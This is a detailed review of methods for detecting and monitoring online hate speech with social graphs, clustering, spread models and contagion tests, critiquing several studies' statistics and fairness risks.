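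The earlier study of hateful Twitter users reported a larger gain. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful account scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC was 95% with the graph and 88% for methods that use only content. Ahmed and colleagues considered the comparison unfair because the baseline was a decision tree with no network information. They trained seven models on the same accounts. The best version of GraphSAGE reached an AUC of 90.8%, but logistic regression without the graph reached 89.9%. GraphSAGE had higher precision, since 46% of the accounts it flagged were hateful according to the annotators, against 38% for logistic regression. Its recall was lower, 77% against 82%.

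*When Large Language Models Do Not Work* (Chen and Yu, 2025) compares a graph network with large language models on incivility, which is not the same as hate speech. It uses Wikipedia discussion comments that crowd workers labelled for personal attacks, aggression and toxicity. The graph links comments with very similar text, so it contains no information about who talks to whom.

They compared their network with twelve language models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4, on data in which about half of the comments were uncivil (the original share was 12% to 15%). These were the results:

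| Task | AUC of graph network | Best AUC of a language model | F1 of graph network | Best F1 of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.883 |
| Aggression | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.892 | 0.877 |
| Toxicity | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.910 | 0.898 |

The graph network ranked comments slightly better on all three tasks, but four language models had a higher F1 on personal attacks. Chen and Yu give no scores for their own model without the graph, so the graph network's lead could come simply from training on many labelled Wikipedia comments. Stronger language models have also appeared since. Their stronger argument for the graph network may be that it is much cheaper to run than a large language model, since a monitor may have to score millions of posts a day.

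In *GASTON*, Wloch, Hebert and colleagues (2026) tested a graph model on hate speech itself, using about 61,000 Reddit comments. Their graph has nodes for users, for posts and comments, and for subreddits, the groups that make up Reddit. Before processing any text, the model represents each subreddit by who posts there, so subreddits with many users in common get similar features. They pre-trained the model on 6.4 million posts and comments by 4.7 million users.

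| Model | F1 on hate speech |
|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 0.841 |
| BERT plus features of the subreddit | 0.889 |
| OMCA, an earlier graph model | 0.916 |
| GASTON | 0.920 |
| GASTON with OMCA's language model | 0.913 |

The method in the second row provides more than half of the gain over BERT without a graph neural network. A builder could add group features to an existing text classifier and test it before trying anything more elaborate. GASTON's small lead over OMCA disappears when both use the same language model, and Wloch and colleagues report no error bars, so the two are probably about equally good. On two small datasets, for stress and offensiveness, BERT with subreddit features did better than GASTON.

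Context helped most when the correct label depended on where someone had posted. In a test of whether comments broke their subreddit's rules, F1 rose from 0.696 for BERT to 0.971 for GASTON. One comment told a user that being pretty enough to get a boyfriend put her "ahead of the rest of us". BERT classified it as acceptable, but it was posted in a subreddit for people with body dysmorphia, where it broke the rule to be kind. Hate speech includes similar cases, such as reclaimed slurs and coded insults, where the graph gives a classifier a clue to the meaning that the words alone don't provide.

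### Judging accounts by their contacts

An account's neighbours can also mislead the classifier. Ahmed and colleagues found that more than half of the harmless accounts GraphSAGE wrongly flagged had hateful neighbours, compared with 3% of those it correctly cleared. Some of the flagged accounts may have been hateful after all, since annotators had mislabelled five of the 20 that were checked more closely. The others mostly belonged to people who posted ambiguous, offensive or negative comments, and their contacts may have led GraphSAGE to flag them.

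Wloch and colleagues present a similar effect as a strength. The subreddit r/TumblrInAction, which Reddit later banned for hate speech, shared many users with other hostile subreddits, and this made GASTON more likely to label borderline comments there as hateful. They give three examples that GASTON flagged and OMCA did not. The dataset labels all three as hateful, but at least two are debatable. One uses a sexist word to insult an athlete for screaming at a referee. Another reads like a transgender person describing how rejection by a partner would feel. If so, the subreddit's overlap with hostile subreddits led the model to flag a member of the group under attack.

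The accounts a user follows can also serve as a proxy for political views. *Predicting Anti-Asian Hateful Users on Twitter during COVID-19* (2021) compares 1,899 American users who began posting anti-Asian slurs during the pandemic with 2,443 who did not. It uses each user's earlier tweets, profile and follows to try to predict who would start. A model given only which of 95 popular accounts a user followed had an average F1 of 0.80, almost as high as the 0.82 of a model given the user's tweets. Combining all the data gave 0.85.

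The accounts that the hateful users followed most included Donald Trump and the television host Tucker Carlson, while the comparison users favoured Barack Obama and The New York Times. A score built on such follows would rise for millions of conservatives who have never posted a slur. If the model correctly classified 81% of hateful users and 81% of other users, and 3% of all users were hateful, only about one in nine of the users it flagged would be hateful. The follows are also limited evidence that hate can be predicted, because some users may have followed these accounts after they started posting slurs. Twitter's API returned only current follows, and the researchers identified the hateful users in May 2020. The paper warns that such tools can be biased, as tools for predicting reoffending have been.

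Counterspeakers, the people who argue against hate, are at particular risk of inflated hate scores. He et al. found that they follow hateful users more often than chance would predict, so a network built on follows may raise their scores. A network built on retweets is less likely to have this problem.

Using the graph does not always make a classifier less fair, however. Text classifiers often mistake African American English for hate, partly because annotators do. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, a neural network that used text and account activity wrongly flagged 20% of harmless African American users and 15% of other harmless users. The best version of GraphSAGE flagged none of the African American users and 11% of the others. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to African American users' tendency to be linked with one another, which gives the model context for words that mean something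 different within the community. The test included only 128 harmless African American users, so GraphSAGE's true error rate for them could still be about 2%.

Mosca, Wich and Groh (2021) found in *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection* that models with information about users and their networks suffered less from bias in the text but had a new bias that came from the user information. *CRUSH* (2022), which learns from users' writing styles, carries a related risk. If all the labelled examples of a dialect are hateful, the model may learn to treat the dialect itself as hateful.

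An operator can check how much an account's flag depends on its contacts by scoring the account again without its edges. In the three-account example, Pete's score falls back to 0.4 and Rosa's to 0.3, while Olga's stays above the threshold because of her own posts. A careful operator would use the graph to choose which accounts a person reviews first, and would call an account hateful only if there was evidence in its own posts. The reviewer could then recognise Pete's coded insult and see that Rosa quotes slurs only to condemn them.

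## Detecting when hateful clusters form

Once every account has a hate score and a place in the graph, a monitor can look for hateful clusters and track whether more are forming. Uyheng and Carley did this for each day of their American and Philippine tweets. Their measures are easy to compute, so someone building a monitor might well copy them, but some are affected by things other than hate.

Uyheng and Carley scored the tweets with a random forest, a classifier that trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their votes. Its features are counts of certain kinds of words, such as pronouns, abusive words and words that name identities, plus the product of every pair of counts. The word lists cover English, Tagalog, Cebuano and other languages, so one classifier could score both countries' tweets. They chose this design because it is quick and easy to interpret, and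 it did better than logistic regression and support vector machines in their tests.

The classifier had accuracy and F1 scores above 83% on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had labelled. Uyheng, Bellutta and Carley (2020), in *From Xenophobia to Political Confrontation*, apparently used the same classifier and describe the 83% as a weighted F1, an average in which each label counts in proportion to its share of the tweets. Since only 5% of those tweets were hate speech, a classifier could reach 83% and still miss most of the hate speech. Uyheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate hate, and neither study reports a test on labelled tweets from the pandemic.

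### How Leiden finds the clusters

Uyheng and Carley divided each day's graph into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck introduced in *From Louvain to Leiden* (2018). The algorithm searches for the clusters that maximise modularity, which is the number of edges inside clusters minus the number expected by chance, divided by the total number of edges. For the eight accounts from Ana to Hugo, the clusters contain 5.5 more edges than expected by chance, out of 13 edges in total, so the modularity is 0.42.

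A large graph has far too many possible divisions to check them all, so Leiden improves one division in steps:

1. Each account starts in its own cluster. The algorithm visits the accounts in random order and moves each one to the cluster where it raises modularity most. After a move, it checks again any neighbours that are not in the account's new cluster.
2. It breaks every cluster back into single accounts and merges them again, but only with others from the same cluster and only if they are well connected to it. Some clusters end up in several parts.
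3. It turns each part into a single node and returns to step 1, with the parts of a cluster starting out together.

Louvain, the older algorithm, has no step 2. Suppose two circles of accounts are connected only through one person who retweets both. Louvain may put everyone in one cluster and later move that person to another. The two circles can then remain a single cluster despite having no link to each other, because Louvain moves accounts one at a time and no single move would improve the clustering. A monitor would average the scores of two unrelated circles, one of which may be hateful and the other harmless. In Traag and colleagues' experiments, up to 25% of Louvain's clusters were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected.

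Leiden guarantees well-connected clusters, but how strong a connection it requires depends on a setting called the resolution. A higher resolution gives more and smaller clusters. *Well-Connected Communities in Real-World and Synthetic Networks* (2023) reports that Leiden never produced a disconnected cluster, but that its clusters tended to be larger and less well connected when it maximised modularity or used a low resolution. Maximising modularity can also hide a small community inside a larger one. This is a problem when looking for hateful communities, which Uyheng and Carley found to be small. They do not report the resolution they used. An operator can run Leiden at several resolutions and give more weight to clusters that appear at most of them.

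Algorithms that maximise modularity find clusters even in graphs that have no real communities. *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025) tested the method on artificial networks and on randomised versions of them, and the method found at least two clusters in every network with ten or more nodes, randomised or not. An operator therefore cannot conclude anything just from finding clusters on a given day. It is more useful to check whether the hateful accounts are concentrated in a few of them.

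### Measuring hate and uniformity

Uyheng and Carley gave each account a daily hate score, the average score of its tweets that day. They dropped clusters of one or two accounts and calculated two numbers for each of the others. Cluster hate is the mean of the account scores:

*H* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *h*ⱼ

Here *n* is the number of accounts in the cluster and *h*ⱼ is the score of account *j*. Homogeneity shows how similar the scores are:

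*O* = log(*H*/σ² + ν)

σ² is the variance of the scores, the average squared distance from their mean, and ν is a tiny positive number that prevents the logarithm of zero. Three invented clusters of four accounts, with natural logarithms, show how *O* behaves.

| Cluster | Account scores | *H* | σ² | *O* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28, 0.30, 0.30, 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.0002 | 7.3 |
| B | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
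| C | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.000025 | 6.9 |

Clusters A and B are equally hateful on average, but everyone in A is moderately hateful, while B contains two very hateful accounts and two harmless ones. *O* is clearly higher for A than for B. Cluster C is barely hateful, yet its *O* is almost as high as A's. *O* measures uniformity, so a high value is a sign of a hateful community only if *H* is high too.

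The formula as printed divides by zero if all accounts in a cluster have the same score. This could happen often. If two people retweet a post and nobody in the cluster tweets anything else that day, a classifier that scores retweets like other tweets will give the author and both retweeters identical scores. Uyheng and Carley do not explain how they handled such clusters.

For each day, they averaged *O* over all clusters, giving each cluster equal weight regardless of size. They also calculated assortativity, which does not depend on clusters. It is the correlation, across all edges in the graph, between the hate score of the account that acts and that of the account it addresses. A value near 1 means accounts interact with others whose scores are similar to their own, 0 means there is no pattern, and a negative value means hateful accounts mostly interact with harmless ones.

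### The rise in March 2020

Average hate never exceeded 0.2 in either country. It stayed fairly stable in the Philippines and rose modestly in the United States. Average *O* rose quickly in both countries during the first 20 days, up to about 24 March, and then declined. It returned to its early March level in the Philippines but fell less in the United States. Uyheng and Carley conclude that hateful users gathered into more coherent communities in March and then dispersed.

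The pattern remained after controls for the number of clusters, their average size and assortativity. Assortativity was negatively correlated with *O* from day to day in the United States (−0.33) and unrelated to it in the Philippines.

Uyheng and Carley suggest that *O* could be high when assortativity is low because many hateful accounts are attacking one harmless account, or because one hateful account is attacking many harmless ones. Their formula supports only the first explanation, and only for large attacks. If nine accounts with a score of 0.6 attack one with a score of 0, *O* is 2.8, and with 99 attackers it is 5.1. If one account with a score of 0.6 attacks nine with a score of 0, *O* is only 0.6, lower than in cluster B. A simpler explanation is that the average of *O* gives a cluster of three accounts the same weight as one of 10,000, while assortativity depends mostly on the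 large clusters, which contain most of the edges.

*O* could also have risen without any hateful users gathering. Hate scores were low overall, so most clusters were probably harmless ones like cluster C, and the average would also rise if these became more uniform. Account scores also vary less when people post more. If everyone tweeted four times as much and each tweet's score varied independently, the variance of account scores would fall to a quarter and *O* would rise by 1.4. That is nearly the entire American range, from 9 to 10.5, and more than the Philippine range, from 6 to 7.

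These values are also surprisingly high. Even with *H* at 0.2, an *O* of 9 means the standard deviation of the scores in a cluster is about 0.005, which is very small for people writing their own tweets. Retweets could explain the small spread, because accounts that share the same post would get nearly the same score. If so, the rise in March may partly reflect more people retweeting the same posts about the pandemic, including harmless ones. Uyheng and Carley did not control for retweets or for the number of tweets per account. Their data also start on 5 March, so they could not compare the rise with an ordinary month.

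An operator can test more directly whether hateful accounts are gathering by measuring the share of the variance in account scores that lies between clusters instead of within them. In the first week of the example with Ana and Hugo, both clusters had the same average, so the share was zero. In the second week, all four hateful accounts were in Ana's cluster, so the share was 100%. This share does not necessarily rise if harmless accounts become more alike. *O* could not be calculated for the second week because everyone in each cluster had the same score.

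The operator can then check whether the result could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the scores among the accounts while keeping the edges as they are. Four hateful accounts can be distributed among eight places in 70 ways, and only two of these put them all in the same cluster, so chance alone would produce the second week's pattern about 3% of the time. On a real graph with thousands of accounts, a computer can run a thousand shuffles and count how many give a share at least as high as the observed one. The operator should also run the test without retweets, because accounts that retweet the same post will share a cluster and a score even if they have no other connection.

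Neither *O* nor the share of variance identifies the community that is forming. Leiden clusters each day's network separately, so an operator who wants to follow one community has to match clusters from one day to the next, for example by their members. If yesterday's hateful cluster had 40 accounts, today's has 50, and 30 accounts are in both, the clusters share half of their 60 distinct accounts and are probably the same community. Uyheng and Carley do not report following individual clusters in this way. Their results show when the average cluster became more uniform, but not how long any hateful community lasted.

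### Small, isolated and hierarchical clusters

Uyheng and Carley also examined which kinds of clusters had more hate. They measured isolation with the E/I index, which is a cluster's external edges minus its internal edges, divided by the total. It ranges from −1, when members communicate only with each other, to +1, when they communicate only with outsiders. Ana's cluster has six internal edges and one external edge, so its index is (1 − 6)/7, or −0.71.

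They measured hierarchy with the Cheeger constant, which reflects how hard it is to cut a cluster in two. Each way of separating off up to half of the accounts gives a ratio, the number of edges cut divided by the number of accounts separated, and the Cheeger constant is the smallest of these ratios. A cluster with a bottleneck, such as two circles of accounts joined by a single edge, has a low value.

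They then fitted a regression with one observation per cluster per day. It estimated how cluster hate changed with each feature, with the others held constant, and allowed for the level of hate carrying over from one day to the next. The standard deviations in brackets show the uncertainty of each estimate. Density is the share of possible edges that exist.

| Feature | United States | Philippines |
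|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | −0.006 (0.000) | −0.003 (0.001) |
| E/I index | −0.015 (0.007) | −0.026 (0.007) |
| Density | −0.043 (0.004) | −0.019 (0.009) |
| Cheeger constant | 0.023 (0.007) | 0.023 (0.007) |

In both countries, hate was higher in clusters that were smaller, more isolated and less dense, and that had a higher Cheeger constant. This agreement is the best evidence that the four effects are not accidents of one country's data. The effects are small, however, and the estimates for the E/I index in the United States and density in the Philippines are the least certain because they are only about two standard deviations from zero.

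The result for hierarchy depends on how one interprets the Cheeger constant. The constant is 2 in Ana's cluster, where everyone is connected to everyone else. In a cluster of the same size with three followers linked only to a leader, it is 1, and in a chain of four accounts it is 0.5. The least hierarchical of the three therefore has the highest value. However, the chain and the cluster with a leader have the same number of edges, and the cluster with a leader has the higher constant. Because the regression holds density constant and hateful clusters were sparse, it is reasonable to interpret a higher value as a leader with followers. An operator who wants to find leaders could directly measure the share of a cluster's edges that involve its most connected account.

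The role of density is less certain than it appears from the table, because Uyheng and Carley's earlier study of bots linked automated accounts to more hate, especially in denser, isolated communities. The regression also cannot show whether isolation makes people more hateful, whether hateful people isolate themselves, or whether others avoid them.

A monitor that ranks clusters by *H* will put small ones at the top even if their accounts score no higher on average. Suppose account scores have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in every cluster. The average of four randomly chosen accounts then has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.005 for 400 accounts. If these averages follow a bell curve, about one small cluster in 44 will exceed 0.2 by chance, and practically no large cluster will. Chance does not explain the regression result, because it produces unusually low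 averages just as often. But the operator should not treat a tiny cluster with a high score as a community until it has kept that score for several days.

### Targets of the hateful clusters

To find the targets, Uyheng and Carley counted words for identities in four categories: gender, race or ethnicity, politics and religion. For each category they measured how steeply cluster hate increased with the number of mentions. In the United States the slope was steepest for race, except in the first two weeks, when it was steepest for politics. In the Philippines it was steepest for politics, except in two weeks when gender overtook it.

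The regression gave a slightly different result, with race having the largest effect in both countries. The effect of race was 0.044 against 0.029 for politics in the United States, and 0.039 against 0.036 in the Philippines. The Philippine difference is too small to matter, because the estimate for race has a standard deviation of 0.003. Uyheng and Carley conclude that race still matters in the Philippines once one accounts for the other identities.

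Part of this result comes from the method, because the classifier uses words for identities as features and may give a cluster that mentions many identities a higher hate score for that reason alone. It also probably scores sexist abuse too low, which would make race look more important than gender. The contrast between the countries is more convincing because the same classifier scored both.

A tweet that names an identity group doesn't always target that group either. Uyheng, Bellutta and Carley studied tweets that mention racism, 518,000 from March 2020 and 176,000 from August, along with the tweets they replied to. They expected to find most of the hate in the tweets being called racist. In August, however, the classifier found significantly more hate in the tweets that mentioned racism, about 1.56% of them. They conclude that people were using accusations of racism as an insult. The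 classifier may also have mistaken some angry counterspeech for hate. A cluster of people angrily condemning anti-Asian racism could therefore look like one that targets people by race.

Uyheng and colleagues also found that targets changed within months. "Chinese" was the most common identity word in the March tweets that people had answered by mentioning racism. By August it had dropped to ninth, and "president" had risen to second, behind "racist". The March to May study, which used a different collection of tweets, found American hate moving the other way, from politics to race. A monitor set up in March for anti-Asian hate would have needed a wider list of targets by the summer.

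Uyheng and Carley interpret the political hate in the Philippines as directed at leaders whom people blamed for handling the pandemic badly. Many definitions of hate speech would exclude this kind of hostility. A government that used the same method for monitoring could receive a list of the clusters angriest with the government, labelled as hate communities.

### What the reproduction numbers show

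Uyheng and Carley also estimated how fast hate spread, using the basic reproduction number, *R*₀. In epidemiology, *R*₀ is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune, and an outbreak grows if it is above 1. They took the formula from Fisman, Hauck and colleagues (2013), in *An IDEA for Short Term Outbreak Projection*:

*I* = (*R*₀ / (1 + *d*)ᵗ)ᵗ

Here *t* is time and *d* is a damping factor that slows the growth as people react to the outbreak. Uyheng and Carley set *I* to the total number of hateful tweets up to day *t* and counted them at three thresholds. The strictest includes only tweets with a hate score of at least 50%, and the others include the top quarter and the top half of all tweets by score. The last column below is calculated from the formula, which peaks at *t* = ln *R*₀ / (2 ln(1 + *d*)).

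| Country | Threshold | *R*₀ | *d* | Day on which the curve peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Score of at least 50% | 1.44 | 0.0036 | 51 |
| United States | Top quarter | 2.04 | 0.0075 | 48 |
| United States | Top half | 2.11 | 0.0079 | 48 |
| Philippines | Score of at least 50% | 1.51 | 0.0041 | 50 |
| Philippines | Top quarter | 2.11 | 0.0079 | 47 |
| Philippines | Top half | 2.16 | 0.0082 | 47 |

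A running total can never fall, but all six curves start falling between about day 47 and day 51 and keep falling until the data end on day 75. Their heights are also wrong. The top half of the 12 million American tweets is 6 million, but the fitted curve reaches about 50 million on day 48 and drops below 200,000 by day 75. The printed values of *R*₀ and *d* therefore cannot describe the running totals.

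The problem arises because the meaning of *I* changed. Fisman and colleagues use it for the number of new cases in each generation of an outbreak, which naturally rises and falls. In *The COVID-19 social media infodemic* (2020), Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues used it for a running total of the people who had posted about the virus, and Uyheng and Carley followed them. Cinelli and colleagues had only 19 days of Twitter data, so their curve may not have had time to turn downwards.

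The unit of time also changed. *Estimating the basic reproduction number at the beginning of an outbreak* explains that the IDEA formula measures time in units based on the serial interval, the delay between one case and the cases it causes. Fisman and colleagues used five days for influenza. With a one-day unit, *R*₀ only equals the number of tweets that one tweet causes if each "generation" takes a day, and retweets often come much faster. If a generation took six hours, a daily factor of 2.11 would correspond to a reproduction number of only about 1.2.

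The formula also omits the starting number of tweets, so a larger count gives a larger *R*₀. Without damping, a topic with 1,000 tweets by day 10 would have an *R*₀ of 2.0 and one with 100,000 would have 3.2, even if both grew by the same percentage each day. This probably explains much of the fall in *R*₀ at the stricter thresholds. Uyheng and Carley also consider the fall expected, because a stricter threshold counts less hate.

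Their conclusion that hate spread about as fast as other COVID-19 information therefore has little support. Cinelli and colleagues estimated an *R*₀ between 1.65 and 2.06 for posts about the virus on Twitter. The four values close to this range come from thresholds that include the top quarter or half of all tweets, most of which are unlikely to be hate speech. The values for tweets classified as probably hateful, 1.44 and 1.51, are below that range. This does not prove that hate spread more slowly, because far fewer tweets meet the strict threshold and Cinelli and colleagues counted people rather than tweets.

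Fitting models to running totals is bad practice even with a suitable formula. Each day's total contains all the earlier days' errors, so the totals form a smooth line that makes the estimate look more precise than it is. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested this on 500 simulated outbreaks at each of three noise levels. Their estimates of *R*₀ from running totals were fairly accurate on average, because they used only the early phase of an outbreak. But intervals that should have contained the true value 99% of the time did so about 25% of the time. King and colleagues recommend never fitting models to running totals. Uyheng and Carley report *R*₀ to four decimal places and give no intervals.

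The six numbers can still serve as a rough comparison between the two countries, since the method, period and thresholds were the same. The Philippine value is 0.05 to 0.07 higher at each threshold, but the Philippine collection was a quarter larger, which would push the values up. The safest conclusion is that the two totals grew in a similar way. A builder should not use the numbers to forecast hate speech or to estimate how many people one hateful tweet influences.

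The totals are more useful than the curves fitted to them. In the United States, hateful tweets began to accumulate faster around day 20, close to the peak of *O*. In the Philippines, the most hateful tweets came slowly for most of March, then surged at the end of the month, and most of them had appeared by the end of April. Uyheng and Carley infer that hate was most plentiful when communities were most organised. Supporting this inference would also require daily totals of all tweets, because the number of hateful tweets rises with the total even if their share stays the same.

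An operator using Fisman and colleagues' formula should apply it as originally intended, counting new hateful posts in each interval. The interval should be about as long as a post takes to provoke others. In an influenza outbreak of 950 cases in Nunavut, Canada, the formula predicted the next generation's cases to within 20% on average. Nobody has shown that it would do as well for hate speech, which news can set off in thousands of people at once. Such a burst can produce the same curve as hate passing from one account to the next, so even a good fit would not show contagion.

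## Measuring how hate spreads between accounts

Hate can multiply among connected accounts because they influence one another or because each would have posted it anyway. The posts and the graph can look the same in both cases. A moderator needs to know which it is, because stopping one account early will also prevent some of its neighbours' hate only if the accounts influence one another.

### Why neighbours post alike

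*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who jump off the same bridge. Ian may have copied Joey, which is contagion. They may have become friends because both enjoy thrills, which is homophily. Or the bridge may have been collapsing, so jumping was safer for both. During the pandemic, news that millions of people read on the same day was a similar shared cause.

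Knowing which account posted hate first does not establish that it influenced the other. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because recent injuries have stopped both from running. Pat soon gains weight, and Lee does so some months later. Someone who knew only about the friendship and the weights might conclude that Lee had followed Pat's example. Two people who became friends because they both blamed China for the virus could likewise post their first slurs weeks apart without influencing each other.

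Shalizi and Thomas prove that the problem is general. In their model, everyone has a hidden trait that affects both their choice of friends and their behaviour. If Ian and Joey are friends, their traits are probably similar, so Joey's past behaviour is a clue to Ian's trait and helps predict what Ian does next, even if neither influences the other. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour does not remove the problem. To isolate influence, researchers have to measure the traits behind the behaviour or the friendships, make strong assumptions, or run an experiment.

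### The shuffle test in COVID-HATE

He and colleagues tried to separate contagion from homophily with a test from Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian, in *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks*. It works like this:

1. Find the time of each user's first hateful tweet.
2. For a number *n*, find the users who had at least *n* hateful neighbours before posting any hate themselves. These are the exposed users.
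3. Calculate the share of exposed users who went on to post hate. This share is the risk.
4. Shuffle the order in which the users first posted hate, leave the graph unchanged, and calculate the risk again. The average over 100 shuffles is the baseline.

Every shuffle keeps the same people posting hate and the same neighbours around them, so similarity between neighbours raises the baseline as well as the real risk. He et al. attribute any risk above the baseline to contagion. If the risk is below the baseline, they conclude that exposure inhibits hate.

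Take four invented accounts in a chain. Umar follows Tess, Vera follows Umar, and Will follows Vera. Tess, Umar and Vera post their first hateful tweets in that order, and Will never posts any. With *n* = 1, the six possible orders give these risks:

| Order of first hateful tweets | Exposed users | Exposed users who then posted hate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tess, Umar, Vera (the real order) | Umar, Vera, Will | Umar, Vera | 0.67 |
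| Tess, Vera, Umar | Umar, Will | Umar | 0.50 |
| Umar, Tess, Vera | Vera, Will | Vera | 0.50 |
| Umar, Vera, Tess | Vera, Will | Vera | 0.50 |
| Vera, Tess, Umar | Umar, Will | Umar | 0.50 |
| Vera, Umar, Tess | Will | – | 0 |

The average of the six is 0.44. The real risk of 0.67 is higher, so the test indicates contagion.

The result depends on who counts as a neighbour. If a user's neighbours include followers as well as the accounts the user follows, the baseline in this example rises to 0.61 and most of the difference disappears. This happens because one of two linked accounts is then always exposed to the other, whichever posts first. He and colleagues write only that they took the neighbours from the social network. Anyone repeating the test should count only the accounts a user follows, because those are the ones whose posts the user is likely to see.

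In COVID-HATE, users with hateful neighbours had an above-baseline risk of posting a first hateful tweet, and the risk rose with the number of such neighbours. For users whose neighbours had posted counterspeech, the risk of posting hate seemed slightly below the baseline. He et al. plot both results but do not state the effect sizes. Their abstract describes exposed users as "highly likely" to become hateful, but a risk can be well above its baseline and still be low. Only 2.9% of users in the dataset were hateful.

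### How news and missing follows affect the test

The baseline assumes that without influence every order is equally likely, which is often wrong. Suppose all four accounts see the same tweet about the "Chinese Virus". Tess, who is online all day, posts a slur within minutes, Umar posts one that evening, and Vera posts one the next day. Nobody has influenced anybody, but they posted in the order shown in the top row of the table, so the test indicates contagion. This may be common in real data, because people who tweet constantly tend to have more followers and also have more chances to post a first hateful tweet early.

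News could also explain why counterspeech appeared to inhibit hate. After a gunman killed eight people in Atlanta on 16 March 2021, six of them Asian women, counterspeech rose by 401% within a week and hateful tweets by 18%. The data end ten days after the shootings, so many people who posted their first hateful tweet in 2020 did so before their neighbours joined the counterspeech. Shuffling hate and counterspeech together puts the counterspeech first about half the time. The baseline would then contain more people who turned hateful after seeing counterspeech than the real data do, and the test would indicate inhibition even if counterspeech had no effect.

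He et al. acknowledge that they did not separate out the influence of external events. An operator can reduce both problems by swapping times only between accounts that tweet about equally often, and by shuffling hate and counterspeech separately, so that each day keeps its real number of each.

The follow graph also introduces errors. It does not show when a follow began, so a person who posts a slur and then starts following established hateful accounts seems to have been exposed to them first. Twitter returned only an account's latest 5,000 followers, which makes the problem worse because recent follows are the most likely to have begun after the hateful tweet. The limit also hides some neighbours, so someone with five hateful neighbours may appear to have two. This makes the rise in risk with each additional neighbour hard to interpret.

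An experiment avoids most of these problems because researchers choose at random whose behaviour they try to change. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Nigerian users of X to receive video messages against ethnic hate, and varied how many of each user's contacts were also assigned to receive them. Users who were not assigned the videos posted about as much hate when many of their contacts were assigned them as when few were. This is weak evidence against contagion because only 3.4% of the accounts that participants reposted were in the trial, and about 78% of the reposted accounts changed from month to month.

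Jahani and colleagues also studied 400 accounts outside the trial that participants had often reposted. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience that was in the treatment group, participants reposted the account's hateful posts 2.9% less and people outside the trial reposted them 2.1% less, although the second effect could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that X shows a post to fewer people when fewer users repost it. If so, hate spreads partly through the platform's ranking algorithm, which a graph of follows or retweets does not include.

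### Which tweets Slovenians passed on

Evkoski and colleagues compared how often people retweeted acceptable and unacceptable tweets, rather than looking for people who turned hateful. Their collection of almost 13 million tweets contains 8.4 million original ones.

| Original tweets | Retweeted | Not retweeted | Share retweeted | Odds of a retweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 708,094 | 5,866,259 | 10.8% | 0.1207 |
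| Unacceptable | 270,282 | 1,518,636 | 15.1% | 0.1780 |

The odds of a retweet are the number of retweeted tweets divided by the number not retweeted. They were 0.1207 for acceptable tweets and 0.1780 for unacceptable ones, an odds ratio of 0.678, so the odds were 47% higher for unacceptable tweets.

Evkoski and colleagues give a 99% confidence interval of 0.678 ± 0.004, which treats the 8.4 million tweets as independent. But the tweets came from only 18,821 accounts, and tweets from the same account are likely to have similar content and a similar audience. Ogburn explains that such dependence reduces the effective sample size to *n*/(1 + *b*/σ²), where σ² is the variance of a single observation and *b* is the sum of the covariances between different observations, divided by *n*. If each account had written 444 tweets, the average, and any two of its tweets had a correlation of 0.1, the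 8.4 million tweets would contain as much information as about 185,000 independent ones. The interval would then run from roughly 0.65 to 0.71, so unacceptable tweets would still clearly have been retweeted more often.

The most extreme tweets did not spread furthest.

| Label | Original tweets | Retweets | Retweets per original tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 6,574,353 | 3,146,906 | 0.48 |
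| Inappropriate (vulgar, but aimed at nobody) | 88,813 | 20,535 | 0.23 |
| Offensive (such as contempt or dehumanisation) | 1,687,730 | 1,427,477 | 0.85 |
| Violent | 12,375 | 2,947 | 0.24 |

The figure for violent tweets is uncertain because the classifier's F1 score for them was only 0.26. The pattern is still plausible, since people may hesitate to make threats under their own names.

The higher retweet rate does not show that hateful content attracts retweets, because the rate may depend more on who posted the tweets than on their content. Suppose two clusters post 1,000 tweets each. In the busy one, half the tweets are unacceptable and people retweet 20% of everything. In the quiet one, a tenth are unacceptable and people retweet 8% of everything. Across both clusters, people would retweet 18% of the unacceptable tweets and about 12% of the acceptable ones, even though nobody in either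 cluster preferred unacceptable tweets. Calculating the odds ratio separately for each cluster would show whether this happened.

On Slovenian Twitter, the right-leaning cluster that posted about 60% of the unacceptable tweets also received more retweets than its size would predict. By the end of 2020, 51% of its tweets were unacceptable, compared with 23% in both the largest left-leaning cluster and a second right-leaning cluster around the Slovenian Democratic Party (SDS). The SDS cluster's share rose while the party was in opposition and fell after it came to power in March 2020. The change of government is a more likely cause of that reversal than contagion.

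Evkoski and colleagues identified 890 influential accounts, fewer than 5% of the total, which wrote 54% of all retweeted tweets. Of the influential accounts that belonged mainly to the most hateful cluster, 58% were anonymous, closed or suspended, compared with 23% in the left-leaning cluster. An operator looking for the source of hateful tweets can therefore begin with a few hundred accounts.

### Hateful authors and echo chambers

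*Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* (Goel, Sahnan and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence that a post's author matters. It analyzes cascades, meaning a post and the chain of reshares or replies it set off, on Reddit and Twitter in 2019 and on Gab, a platform with almost no moderation, in 2020 and 2021. Users count as highly hateful if they had written at least five hateful posts. The last column gives the largest gap between the cumulative size distributions of cascades started by users who differ in hatefulness.

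| Platform | Edge | Share of cascades larger than 50 that highly hateful users started | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reply | Over 70% | 0.198 |
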